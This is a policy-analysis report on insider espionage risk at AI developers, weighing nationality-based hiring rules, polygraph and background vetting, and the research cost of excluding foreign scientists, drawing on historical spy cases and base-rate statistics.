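Saudi Arabia's best-documented operation inside an American technology company used both a US citizen and a Saudi citizen. In 2019, prosecutors charged Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed media partnerships at Twitter, with acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. They alleged that Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen and Twitter engineer, had accessed confidential user data, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023). Prosecutors also charged a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, with working under Saudi direction, according to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the charges, and a jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. The same approach could work at an AI developer, although Twitter was not one.

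Other thefts benefit an American competitor. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer, downloaded files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. The theft came to light after a supplier accidentally copied someone from the Google project on an email containing an Uber circuit design. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the next year. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok model before he was due to join OpenAI.

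Thieves can also come from friendly countries. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

### What the larger counts measure

The longest-running study of American spies comes from PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) uses published sources to categorise the backgrounds, jobs, methods and motives of 209 people. It covers classic spying, leaks, unregistered work for foreign governments, export violations and economic espionage, and compares people who began before 1980, in the 1980s, and from 1990 onwards.

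Because the study is about Americans, it can't show whether foreign nationals spy more often than Americans. Nearly everyone in it would have satisfied a citizens-only rule. It does show why the government asks citizens about their foreign ties. In the 2008 edition, which covered 173 people, about a third of those who began spying after 1990 were naturalised citizens, compared with about one in twenty US citizens in 2000. More than half had relatives or close friends abroad.

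Those figures support looking at foreign ties, but they don't show how many people with the same ties never spied. They also come from a period when intelligence agencies were hiring linguists and people who knew other countries, so naturalised citizens may have been more common among staff with access to secrets than in the general population.

Alex Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) compares spies with the population. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, published the study. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born, and 12 had unknown origins.

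Over those 30 years, the United States averaged roughly 34 million foreign-born and 255 million native-born residents. Dividing the cases by these populations gives about one known offender a year for every 1.1 million foreign-born residents and one for every 13 million native-born residents. The foreign-born rate is about 11 times as high, though both rates are tiny.

That ratio is a poor guide to AI laboratories because most residents have nothing worth stealing. A fairer comparison would count only people with access to valuable secrets, and nobody knows how many of those are foreign-born. The ratio changes a lot with the assumption:

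| Assumed foreign-born share of people with access | Foreign-born rate relative to native-born rate |
|---|---|
| 12%, as in the general population | 11 times |
| 25% | 4.6 times |
| 40% | 2.3 times |

For commercial technology, where the foreign-born share of the workforce is high, the true ratio may be nearer the bottom of the table. For classified information, the ratio may be higher than 11, because so few foreign-born people have access to such information. The foreign-born group also includes naturalised citizens, whom a citizens-only employer could still hire.

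A more recent collection, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, lists 224 reported instances up to 2023. Nearly half involved hacking, which can be done without working for the target. Of the cases with an identified culprit, about one in ten involved someone who wasn'tChinese, usually an American whom Chinese officials had recruited. The survey includes only cases linked to China, so it can't be used to compare China with other countries, or immigrants with natives.

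### When and why people turn

Most known insiders seem to have joined their employer in good faith. In 2013, Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published a study of about 120 British insider cases from the public and private sectors. In 76% of cases, the insider had acted on their own initiative. Only 6% had joined intending to abuse their access. The cases included fraud and leaks as well as spying, so the share of planted insiders could be higher in foreign intelligence operations.

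Ding's case fits this pattern, since he had worked at Google for three years before the thefts began. When he was arrested in 2024, the US attorney said he had been "secretly working to enrich himself and two companies" in China, according to the US Department of Justice. An interviewer in 2019 could have learned that he was Chinese, but could not have known that a start-up would offer him a senior job in 2022.

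PERSEREC's 2008 edition found that divided loyalties had become a more common motive for spying since 1990, and that 80% of the spies who began after that year received no payment. Two thirds had volunteered rather than waiting for a recruiter. These findings are probably the best argument for treating foreign attachments as a risk, because someone who spies out of loyalty may have no debts or unexplained wealth for a credit check to find. But people aren't always loyal to the country they are citizens of, and plenty of foreign nationals have left countries whose governments they despise.

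### Spies nobody has caught

All these counts include only people the authorities identified. Victor Manuel Rocha, a naturalised citizen who became a US ambassador, secretly worked for Cuba for about four decades before his arrest in 2023, so a count made in 2020 would have missed him. Private companies may also fire thieves quietly to avoid bad publicity, and those cases never reach court.

Undetected cases make every measured rate too low, but they distort the ratio between foreign-born and native-born insiders only if one group is easier to catch. If investigators catch 40% of foreign-born insiders and 20% of native-born ones, a true ratio of 5.5 will look like 11. If foreign-born insiders are harder to catch because an intelligence service trains them, the true ratio is higher than it looks.

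Some evidence suggests that investigators have looked harder at people of Chinese descent. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied a sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. People of Chinese heritage made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% from 2009 on. About one in five Asian defendants were never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, explicitly directed prosecutors towards China.

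Kim's results mean that the number of prosecutions partly reflects where prosecutors looked. The extra attention wasn't baseless, since most of the Asian defendants were guilty of something serious and China runs a large effort to acquire American technology. But an employer that takes its risk estimate directly from those prosecutions will probably overstate the difference between foreigners and citizens.

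### What a citizens-only rule would change

Suppose that foreign nationals are a share *f* of an employer's staff, and that each is *k* times as likely as a citizen to become a malicious insider in a given year. They then account for this share of expected insiders:

fk / (fk + 1 − f)

This illustration assumes an employer with 1,000 staff, 40% of them foreign, a *k* of 5, and a citizen rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. The citizen rate is about 1,300 times the native-born rate in Nowrasteh's count, to allow for staff who have something worth stealing and for insiders who are never caught. That rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

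The expected number of insiders per year is 0.06 among the 600 citizens (600 × 1/10,000) and 0.20 among the 400 foreign staff (400 × 5/10,000). The total is 0.26, or about one insider every four years, and foreign staff account for 77% of it. Replacing all 400 with citizens would lower the total to 0.10, or one every ten years.

| Staff | Foreign share | *k* | Citizen rate per year | Expected insiders per year | Foreign share of insiders | Expected insiders if all staff are citizens |
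|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.14 | 57% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 11 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 | 56% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.026 | 77% | 0.010 |
| 20 | 40% | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0052 | 77% | 0.0020 |

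At *k* = 5, a citizens-only rule cuts expected insiders by more than 60%, a serious reduction, but 1,999 out of every 2,000 foreign employees still do nothing wrong in a given year. Nationality can therefore be a useful predictor for a large group but of very little help in assessing an individual candidate.

The last row is probably closest to a specialist evaluation team. Excluding its eight foreign members would prevent, on average, one insider about every 310 years. An employer could still think the exclusion worthwhile if the team could take a frontier model's weights, but it would be hard to justify for protecting a routine benchmark.

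The value of the rule therefore depends on how much harm an insider could do. In the 1,000-person example, the rule prevents 0.16 insiders a year. If each insider would cause $1 billion of damage, the rule saves an expected $160 million a year, or $400,000 for each of the 400 posts. If each would cause $10 million of damage, it saves $4,000 per post a year, which would barely cover the cost of advertising the post. These figures leave out the cost of losing the 400 people.

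#### Who replaces them

The calculation assumes that the 400 replacements are no riskier than the citizens already there. Some would probably be naturalised citizens with the same kinds of relatives and business contacts abroad as the people they replaced. If 100 of them had the same risk as the foreign staff, the expected number of insiders would fall to 0.14 instead of 0.10.

A rule based on the export term "foreign person" would reduce the risk less because it would not exclude green card holders. If half of the 400 had green cards, the expected number of insiders would fall only to 0.18. The rule would not have excluded Alfozan.

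The average can also hide large differences between countries. Suppose that 100 of the foreign staff come from states that spy aggressively and are 17 times as likely as citizens to become insiders, while the other 300, from places such as Canada and the Netherlands, are no riskier than citizens. The average *k* is still 5, but replacing those 100 with citizens would reduce the risk as much as replacing all 400. This makes a blanket bar look wasteful, but it is also the best statistical case for restricting particular nationalities. Even in the riskier group, about 998 in every 1,000 would do nothing wrong in a given year.

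#### If foreign services recruit citizens instead

A foreign intelligence service that can't place or recruit its own nationals may recruit citizens instead. In the first example, the 400 foreign staff produce 0.20 expected insiders a year, but would produce only 0.04 at the citizen rate. The other 0.16 is the extra risk associated with being foreign. If the employer replaces them all with citizens and foreign services don't respond, total expected insiders fall from 0.26 to 0.10 a year. If the services make up half of the 0.16 by recruiting citizens, the total falls only to 0.18. If they make up all of it, the total stays at 0.26.

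If foreign nationals were excluded, a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to replace every lost recruit with an American, since a Chinese officer can more easily pressure an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai than one whose parents live in Ohio. But the recruitment of Americans in the Twitter and China cases shows that some replacement is realistic. These recruits might also be harder to notice if colleagues believed that anyone who had passed a passport check was safe.

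Citizens in senior positions are attractive targets for foreign intelligence services too, and restricting the nationality of staff would not address that risk.

### Leaving is different from stealing

Some knowledge moves abroad legally. The intelligence company Strider reported in *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went on to support research programmes in China between 1987 and 2021. Only 15 had been permanent staff, and many of the rest were visitors or postdoctoral researchers. Some later worked on subjects with military uses, such as hypersonic missiles and submarine noise.

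An American defence planner might reasonably worry more about this than about Ding. But taking a job in China is not a crime in itself, and Strider did not show that the scientists as a group stole anything. Engineers who leave keep what they have learned, including their judgement about which experiments fail, and an employer cannot demand that back as it can a laptop.

Lawful departure is also much more common than theft on any plausible figures. Ten of the 100 China-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced had moved to Chinese institutions within six years. At the illustrative rate for foreign staff, the expected number of malicious insiders among 100 people over the same period would be 0.3. Counting the ten departures as insider cases would make the espionage problem look more than 30 times as large.

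The two problems also need different responses. Logs and searches may catch a thief, but they won't stop a scientist from resigning and flying home. An employer worried about departures could offer better pay, help with green cards, or delay access to the most sensitive methods until a scientist has stayed for a while. Excluding foreigners prevents them from learning those methods, but it also gives them a good reason to take their skills to China sooner.

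### What the companies are doing

The large developers are spending heavily on people who look for spies. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to data that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces. OpenAI's hires rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Ma reports that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

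These figures reflect concern about espionage but don't measure how much of it occurs, and some of the jobs may involve outside threats such as hackers. But Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), an account of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI has separate private and public meeting rooms with different access rules. Other Meta employees can't enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

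Measures like these apply to citizens too, so they still work if a foreign intelligence service changes whom it recruits. But they are expensive. An evaluator with 20 staff could hardly pay for one counterintelligence specialist, let alone 33.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. It also says that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to try. An applicant using a false identity can also falsely claim to be American, so even an employer that hires only citizens would have to check more than an applicant's passport.

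## How well does vetting find insiders?

Vetting has to find a few dishonest people among many honest ones. When dishonest people are rare enough, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent.

Bayes' rule shows how large the problem is. In words, the chance that someone who fails a test is a spy equals the number of spies who fail divided by the total number of people who fail. In symbols, with S for "is a spy" and F for "fails the test":

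P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / (P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | not S) × P(not S))

P(S) is the base rate, here the share of test takers who are spies. P(F | S) is the share of spies who fail, and P(F | not S) is the share of innocent people who fail.

### A polygraph for 10,000 people

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, gives a well-known hypothetical in which 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if you picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar's chart would look more deceptive 90% of the time.

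The agency has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. The first three rows below come from the review, and the chances are calculated from those rows.

| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
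| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

For the first threshold, Bayes' rule gives (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or about 0.005. An employee who fails is still 99.5% likely to be innocent, and an agency that dismissed everyone who failed would lose about 200 honest people for each spy. The second threshold fails far fewer honest employees, but passing it only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245.

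Real polygraphs are probably worse than this. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory datasets, and nearly all the research concerns specific events, such as a mock theft. People know whether they took part in a mock theft, but a screening question such as whether you have ever revealed classified information is much vaguer, and honest people may worry about the answer. Trained spies may also be able to control their responses. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that a failed test should at most trigger an investigation.

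The numbers are even less favourable for a small AI evaluator. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a team of 20 with eight foreign members would have 0.0052 malicious insiders a year. If the whole team took the polygraph every year at the first threshold, about three innocent colleagues would fail annually, and the test would catch one insider every 240 years. Even if only the foreign members were tested, and they were five times as likely as citizens to be malicious, about 1 in 400 of those who failed would be malicious.

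### Why a background investigation is different

A polygraph session produces one judgement from one kind of evidence, while a background investigation collects many facts, often from people and records the applicant doesn't control. An adjudicator can also ask about anything that looks wrong, such as a large debt, which may turn out to be a hospital bill.

Combining independent checks can help a lot. Suppose everyone who fails the first test in the example takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first's. About 6 spies and 256 innocent people would fail both, so the chance that any one of them is a spy rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. A third such test would raise it to 11%, but by then about half the spies would have passed at least one test. Real checks are less independent than this, because a spy with a good cover story can use it on the investigator, the referees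 and the polygraph examiner.

No agency seems to have published how often background investigations catch spies or reject harmless people. These rates would be very hard to measure, because an agency never learns what a rejected applicant would have done with access, and it may take decades to discover that it hired a spy. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other checks but found no serious research on doing so. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of work at PERSEREC and elsewhere, concludes that understanding of some insider threats has improved but significant gaps remain.

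Even an accurate check before hiring is limited by when it happens. Nearly all the insiders in the British study turned against their employers only after they had joined, so investigators might have found debts or a bad temper before hiring them, but not a plot.

### People who never apply

Vetting can also work by prompting unsuitable applicants to withdraw. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, 30 withdraw when they learn about the polygraph, and the agency rejects 10. Some of the 30 probably had something to hide, so counting only the rejections would miss part of vetting's effect. Others may have been honest people who disliked the questions or found another job during the wait, so it would be wrong to count all 30 as successes.

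The National Research Council thought that any test could deter wrongdoing and prompt admissions if people believed in it, even if it wasn't valid. There was plenty of anecdotal evidence that people confess during polygraphs, but no direct scientific evidence on how useful polygraphs are for getting confessions. An agency that relies on people believing in a test has little reason to publish the test's error rate.

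According to the review, overconfidence in polygraphs could lead managers to relax other precautions, and skilled staff might leave because of false accusations or the fear of them.

### Four insiders who held clearances

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985. By 1989 he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 despite signs that he lied about his finances, according to The Washington Post's account of a draft report by the CIA's inspector general (relayed in Deseret News, *Warnings on Ames ignored, report says*). The draft also criticised officials for not following up information about his spending in 1990. He came under suspicion because the CIA was losing its Soviet agents and investigators eventually matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him on 21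 February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 while working for the FBI, which never gave him a polygraph. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported in 1990 that Hanssen had unexplained cash, but nobody pursued it. Hanssen could search the bureau's case files for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. For years the FBI instead suspected Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer who spent well over a year on leave despite passing a polygraph. The bureau identified Hanssen only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that contained a recording of Hanssen's voice.

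Ana Montes is the clearest example of someone who was already a spy when she was hired. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, where she became its senior Cuba analyst. She took almost no money, so there was little for a financial check to find, and she memorised documents instead of removing them. She also passed a polygraph. *Stamp out polygraphs*, an opinion article, blames false confidence in the polygraph for letting her and Ames continue spying. That may be part of the explanation, but a colleague also reported his suspicions about her in 1996, and the security officer who interviewed her let the matter drop. The officer remembered her four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent.

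Edward Snowden copied huge numbers of classified files as a contractor at the National Security Agency. A private company had reinvestigated him in 2011. A later government review found that the company had not verified his account of an earlier security violation, and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A better investigation might have raised doubts about him, but it could not have found most of the copying, which came later. The public learned who he was because he identified himself to journalists in June 2013.

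Routine vetting exposed none of the four. All were American citizens from birth, so a citizens-only rule would have let them in too. But these cases are famous because vetting failed, and a list like this leaves out anyone an investigator turned away. The cases can therefore help show how vetting fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### When the warning is already in the file

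In at least three of these cases, someone had useful information and the organisation didn't act on it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from failures of this kind for people who guard nuclear material. These include not assuming that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will report warning signs, or that managers will respond to them. Bunn and Sagan write that insiders carried out or helped with every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known.

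The example closest to AI evaluation is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though some scientists still doubt parts of the evidence. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. He had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague and alarmed people who treated him, yet he kept his access to anthrax for years.

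Bunn and Sagan blame organisations more than individual investigators. Managers think betrayal happens elsewhere, colleagues don't want to ruin someone's career, and each office has only part of the information. Staff also break security rules that get in the way of their work, until a real breach looks normal.

Some of this is hindsight. Many employees drink too much, buy expensive cars or send strange emails, and nearly all of them are harmless, so warning signs produce false positives just as polygraphs do. A manager who reported every sign would soon have a backlog and an unhappy team. The sensible response to most signs is probably a conversation, perhaps with a temporary limit on access.

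### Does continuous vetting do better?

Continuous vetting deals with the timing problem, because an automated check of police records can find an arrest within days instead of at the next reinvestigation. A feed of financial records could have flagged Ames's deposits years earlier, though someone would still have had to act on the alert.

Continuous vetting would have helped much less with Montes, whose finances and police record were unremarkable. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, leaked classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, after the Pentagon had enrolled its cleared staff in an early version of continuous vetting. Superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had warned him, but some failed to tell security officials everything they knew. Journalists and the FBI traced him after the documents spread online.

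The public figures on continuous vetting cover enrolments, alerts and waiting times, but it is unclear how many malicious insiders the vetting has caught. The growing backlog of alerts awaiting follow-up is a bad sign, because alerts offer no protection until someone reads them.

Officials hope AI will help with the workload. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The reduction from months to hours can apply only to parts of the process, since full investigations still took months that spring. The claim is also only about speed, and faster checks are not necessarily more accurate, although they might give investigators more time for difficult cases.

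### Automated screening of researchers

American agencies that fund research have begun using similar tools to look for foreign ties. Graham's *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department screens grant applicants with AI. The Pentagon plans to automate much of its screening after its inspector general found that two overseers were too few for more than 27,000 research awards, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026).

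No agency seems to have published an error rate for these tools. The closest evidence is two mistakes in a House committee report that used AI to help identify 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with alleged links to the Chinese government. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded because it mentioned other work that the Pentagon had funded. Nobody has said how many of the 1,400 entries they checked, so these two errors don't establish how accurate the list is.

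Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that human investigators in the China Initiative had confused co-authorship with direct contact, and old ties with current ones. Software that learns from publication and affiliation records could repeat these errors on a much larger scale. The Pentagon won't disclose its criteria or how it weights them, which makes its vetting difficult for outsiders to check.

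Missing paperwork is a more basic problem, because software can't compare a researcher's disclosures with other records if the disclosures aren't there. The inspector general found that about 80% of the Air Force funding transactions it sampled lacked documents that could reveal troubling relationships.

In fiscal years 2024 and 2025, five agencies used software and human review to check over 28,000 proposals from small businesses, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (November 2026). They identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks, or about six for every 100 proposals. GAO doesn't say how many led to harm, so the figures don't show the false-positive rate.

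An earlier audit, GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024), describes what agencies did with individual flags:

| What the agency found | What it decided |
|---|---|
| Staff had published with co-authors abroad who were not part of the project | Made the award |
| A staff member had studied in a country of concern, but had no ties there within the past ten years | Made the award |
| The applicant had a small investment from a company partly owned by a Chinese state defence firm | Made the award, with extra monitoring |
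| The lead researcher had probably taken undisclosed money from a Chinese recruitment programme | Refused |
| The applicant held patents with a Chinese government-affiliated university and hid funding from a Chinese investor | Refused |

A simple filter for foreign connections would have treated all five alike. The reviewers considered how recent and close each tie was, and whether the applicant had been open about it. These distinctions are sensible, but GAO chose the examples to illustrate the process, so they don't show how often reviewers judge correctly.

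The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has the best outcome data. It received 697 allegations of foreign interference between 2017 and 2025 and found disclosure violations in 264 (38%) of them, according to GAO's *Research Security*, an October 2026 audit. That rate is far higher than in the polygraph example, mainly because an allegation gives investigators a specific reason to look at one person. But a disclosure violation can be an omission on a form and is rarely evidence of spying. NIH generally doesn't check disclosures against outside sources unless it receives an allegation, so nobody knows how many violations it misses.

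### Foreign applicants

Investigators often have less information about foreign applicants. A British or American investigator can't expect frank answers from Chinese police about a Chinese applicant, and asking may alert the government the investigator is worried about. Finding nothing is then useless as evidence, because the result would be the same for an honest applicant and a spy. A hostile intelligence service could also supply clean records for someone it wanted to place.

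Relatives pose a different problem because they can expose an applicant to pressure even when she is completely honest about them. The Shanghai-born engineer can list her parents' address and describe how often she calls. An investigator can confirm this but can't predict whether a security officer will visit her parents in three years. Vetting measures how exposed she is to pressure, not how she would respond. An employer can reduce the danger by making it easy and safe for her to report an approach, but this only works if she doesn't expect to lose her job for reporting it.

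False suspicion harms some groups more than others. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the bodily responses that polygraph examiners expect from liars. Losing a job can also do more damage to a foreigner. A dismissed engineer on an H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

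NIH's data show mixed evidence of bias. Asian researchers made up most of the cases, and GAO's *Research Security* (January 2026) found that the difference in investigations by race remained statistically significant after adjusting for citizenship and year. But the share of cases that ended in a serious violation did not differ significantly by race. If NIH had been pursuing Asian researchers on weaker evidence, that share should have been lower for them. Andrew Kim's study of prosecutions did find such a gap, so the grant reviews may have been fairer than the courts.

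Even if vetting is equally accurate for every group, more innocent people will come under suspicion in a group that is investigated more. China was the country of concern in 570 of the 657 allegations that GAO examined, and NIH attributes the pattern to Beijing's recruitment efforts. That explanation is reasonable, but innocent researchers can still have their funding put on hold. None of the five big funding agencies had tested whether its safeguards prevent discrimination. The Energy Department rejected GAO's advice to do so, arguing that it had designed its process to be fair.

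### What defenders of vetting say

David Cattler, who ran DCSA until September 2025, accepts that automated tools can't judge context or intent. He argues that with so many researchers and duplicate alerts, human analysts need software to direct them to the cases that matter. He told C4ISRNET that people can deceive both interviewers and computers, but that the two kinds of review together are "incredibly powerful". Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter research security, would give software a smaller role, such as comparing disclosure forms with blacklists, and hire more people who know the languages and rules involved.

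A flag also need not ruin anyone if it only prompts an investigation. In the polygraph example, investigating all 1,606 people who failed, at an assumed $10,000 each, would cost the agency about $16 million, or $2 million for each of the eight spies. That is a small sum compared with the damage Ames did. For the evaluator with 20 staff, the same policy would cost nearly $8 million per insider, which might still be worthwhile if the team could copy a frontier model's weights. But this defence assumes that the investigation can tell who is guilty. The National Research Council pointed out that no better test exists for people who fail a polygraph, whereas doctors can follow a poor screening test with a better one.

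Defenders can also point out that millions of Americans hold clearances and very few are known to have spied. Vetting may deserve some of the credit, but most people wouldn't betray their employer anyway. Measuring how much vetting contributes would require granting clearances at random, which no government is likely to do.

AI developers could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. Gekker and colleagues propose vetting adapted to sensitive AI access, though it is not on their experts' list of the ten most important priorities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give regulators a confidential annex containing their vetting procedures, records of security violations and insider-risk statistics. The most useful statistics would be how many people each check flagged, how many of those flags an investigation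 confirmed, and how many confirmed insiders had passed every check.

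## What is lost when foreign researchers are excluded?

A citizens-only rule rejects every foreign candidate without the individual assessment that vetting involves, so the loss depends on what those people would have contributed. Nobody seems to have measured this loss for AI evaluation. But governments have previously excluded scientists by ancestry, birthplace or visa quota, and economists have compared the departments, fields and firms that lost people with similar ones that didn't. Economists call these natural experiments because a government, rather than the person running the study, decided who would lose people.

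### Germany after 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the removal of civil servants who had a Jewish parent or grandparent, or whose politics it distrusted. Most professors were civil servants. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) traces the effect on mathematics. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while the University of Munich lost none. The dismissed professors were younger on average than those who stayed, and they had produced 47% of the 224 professors' recent work, weighted by citations.

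Waldinger followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938, and compared students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that lost none. A drop of one standard deviation in the average quality of a department's professors, roughly the usual gap between a department and the national average, cut a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. These effects are large, since only 24% of the whole sample published in a top journal and 19% became full professors.

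Some departments' average quality rose after they lost researchers. The technical university in Aachen, for example, lost three of its seven mathematicians, but the three had been less productive than their colleagues. An employer therefore can't estimate what it loses by excluding researchers just from how many it excludes.

Universities also took years to fill most of the posts left by the people they had dismissed. Few suitable mathematicians were looking for work, and the German states wouldn't pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

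*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output never fully recovered. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. The difference may be smaller today because modern research depends more on expensive equipment.

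The harm from losing a colleague depended on how people had worked together. *Peer Effects in Science*, another study of the dismissals, found that professors became less productive after losing good co-authors, but not after losing colleagues in their own department. It was students who depended on the department's faculty. An evaluation team probably has both kinds of working relationship, since new testers learn from experienced ones and specialists write tests together.

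### The chemists who reached America

German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists, and 26 of them found work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares patenting by American inventors in 60 patent classes where the émigrés had been active with 106 classes where only other German chemists had been. After 1933, the Americans' patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

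The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom. To check, the study used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, since nobody had chosen those with the American market in mind. This gave an even larger increase of 71%. The estimate shrank most when the study allowed for existing trends in each class, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The growth came mainly from Americans who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors in the same fields did not become more productive. A couple of dozen people therefore seem to have changed what a much larger group worked on. American employers turned some of the émigrés away. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

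The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* found that the Americans who competed with them produced fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that they had greatly increased the total.

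Both results can be right. University posts and journal pages were limited in the short run, so an arriving Soviet mathematician could displace an American, while the chemical industry had room to grow. An evaluation team with a fixed budget is probably more like a mathematics department. If it hires a foreigner, it may have to turn down a citizen, and it then gains only the difference in ability between the two. It gains much more if the post would otherwise stay empty.

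### The American quotas of the 1920s

The United States ran nearly the reverse experiment. Laws passed in 1921 and 1924 set immigration quotas by nationality that severely cut arrivals from eastern and southern Europe. Congress wanted to keep out low-skilled workers and explicitly exempted professors and students.

*Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) uses biographies of 82,094 American scientists to estimate how many scientists the United States lost after the 1924 immigration quotas. Before 1924, about as many scientists arrived from eastern and southern Europe as from northern and western Europe. Afterwards, arrivals from eastern and southern Europe fell behind, and by the mid-1950s the United States had lost an estimated 1,164 scientists, or about 38 a year. The losses included about 122 professors and 670 people who would have come as students, even though the quotas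 applied to neither group.

The study then compared fields in which many eastern and southern Europeans had published before the quotas with other fields. After 1924, American scientists patented 30% less in the affected fields, relative to the rest. There was no such decline in Canada, which did not have these quotas, so it is unlikely that ideas in the affected fields were just running out.

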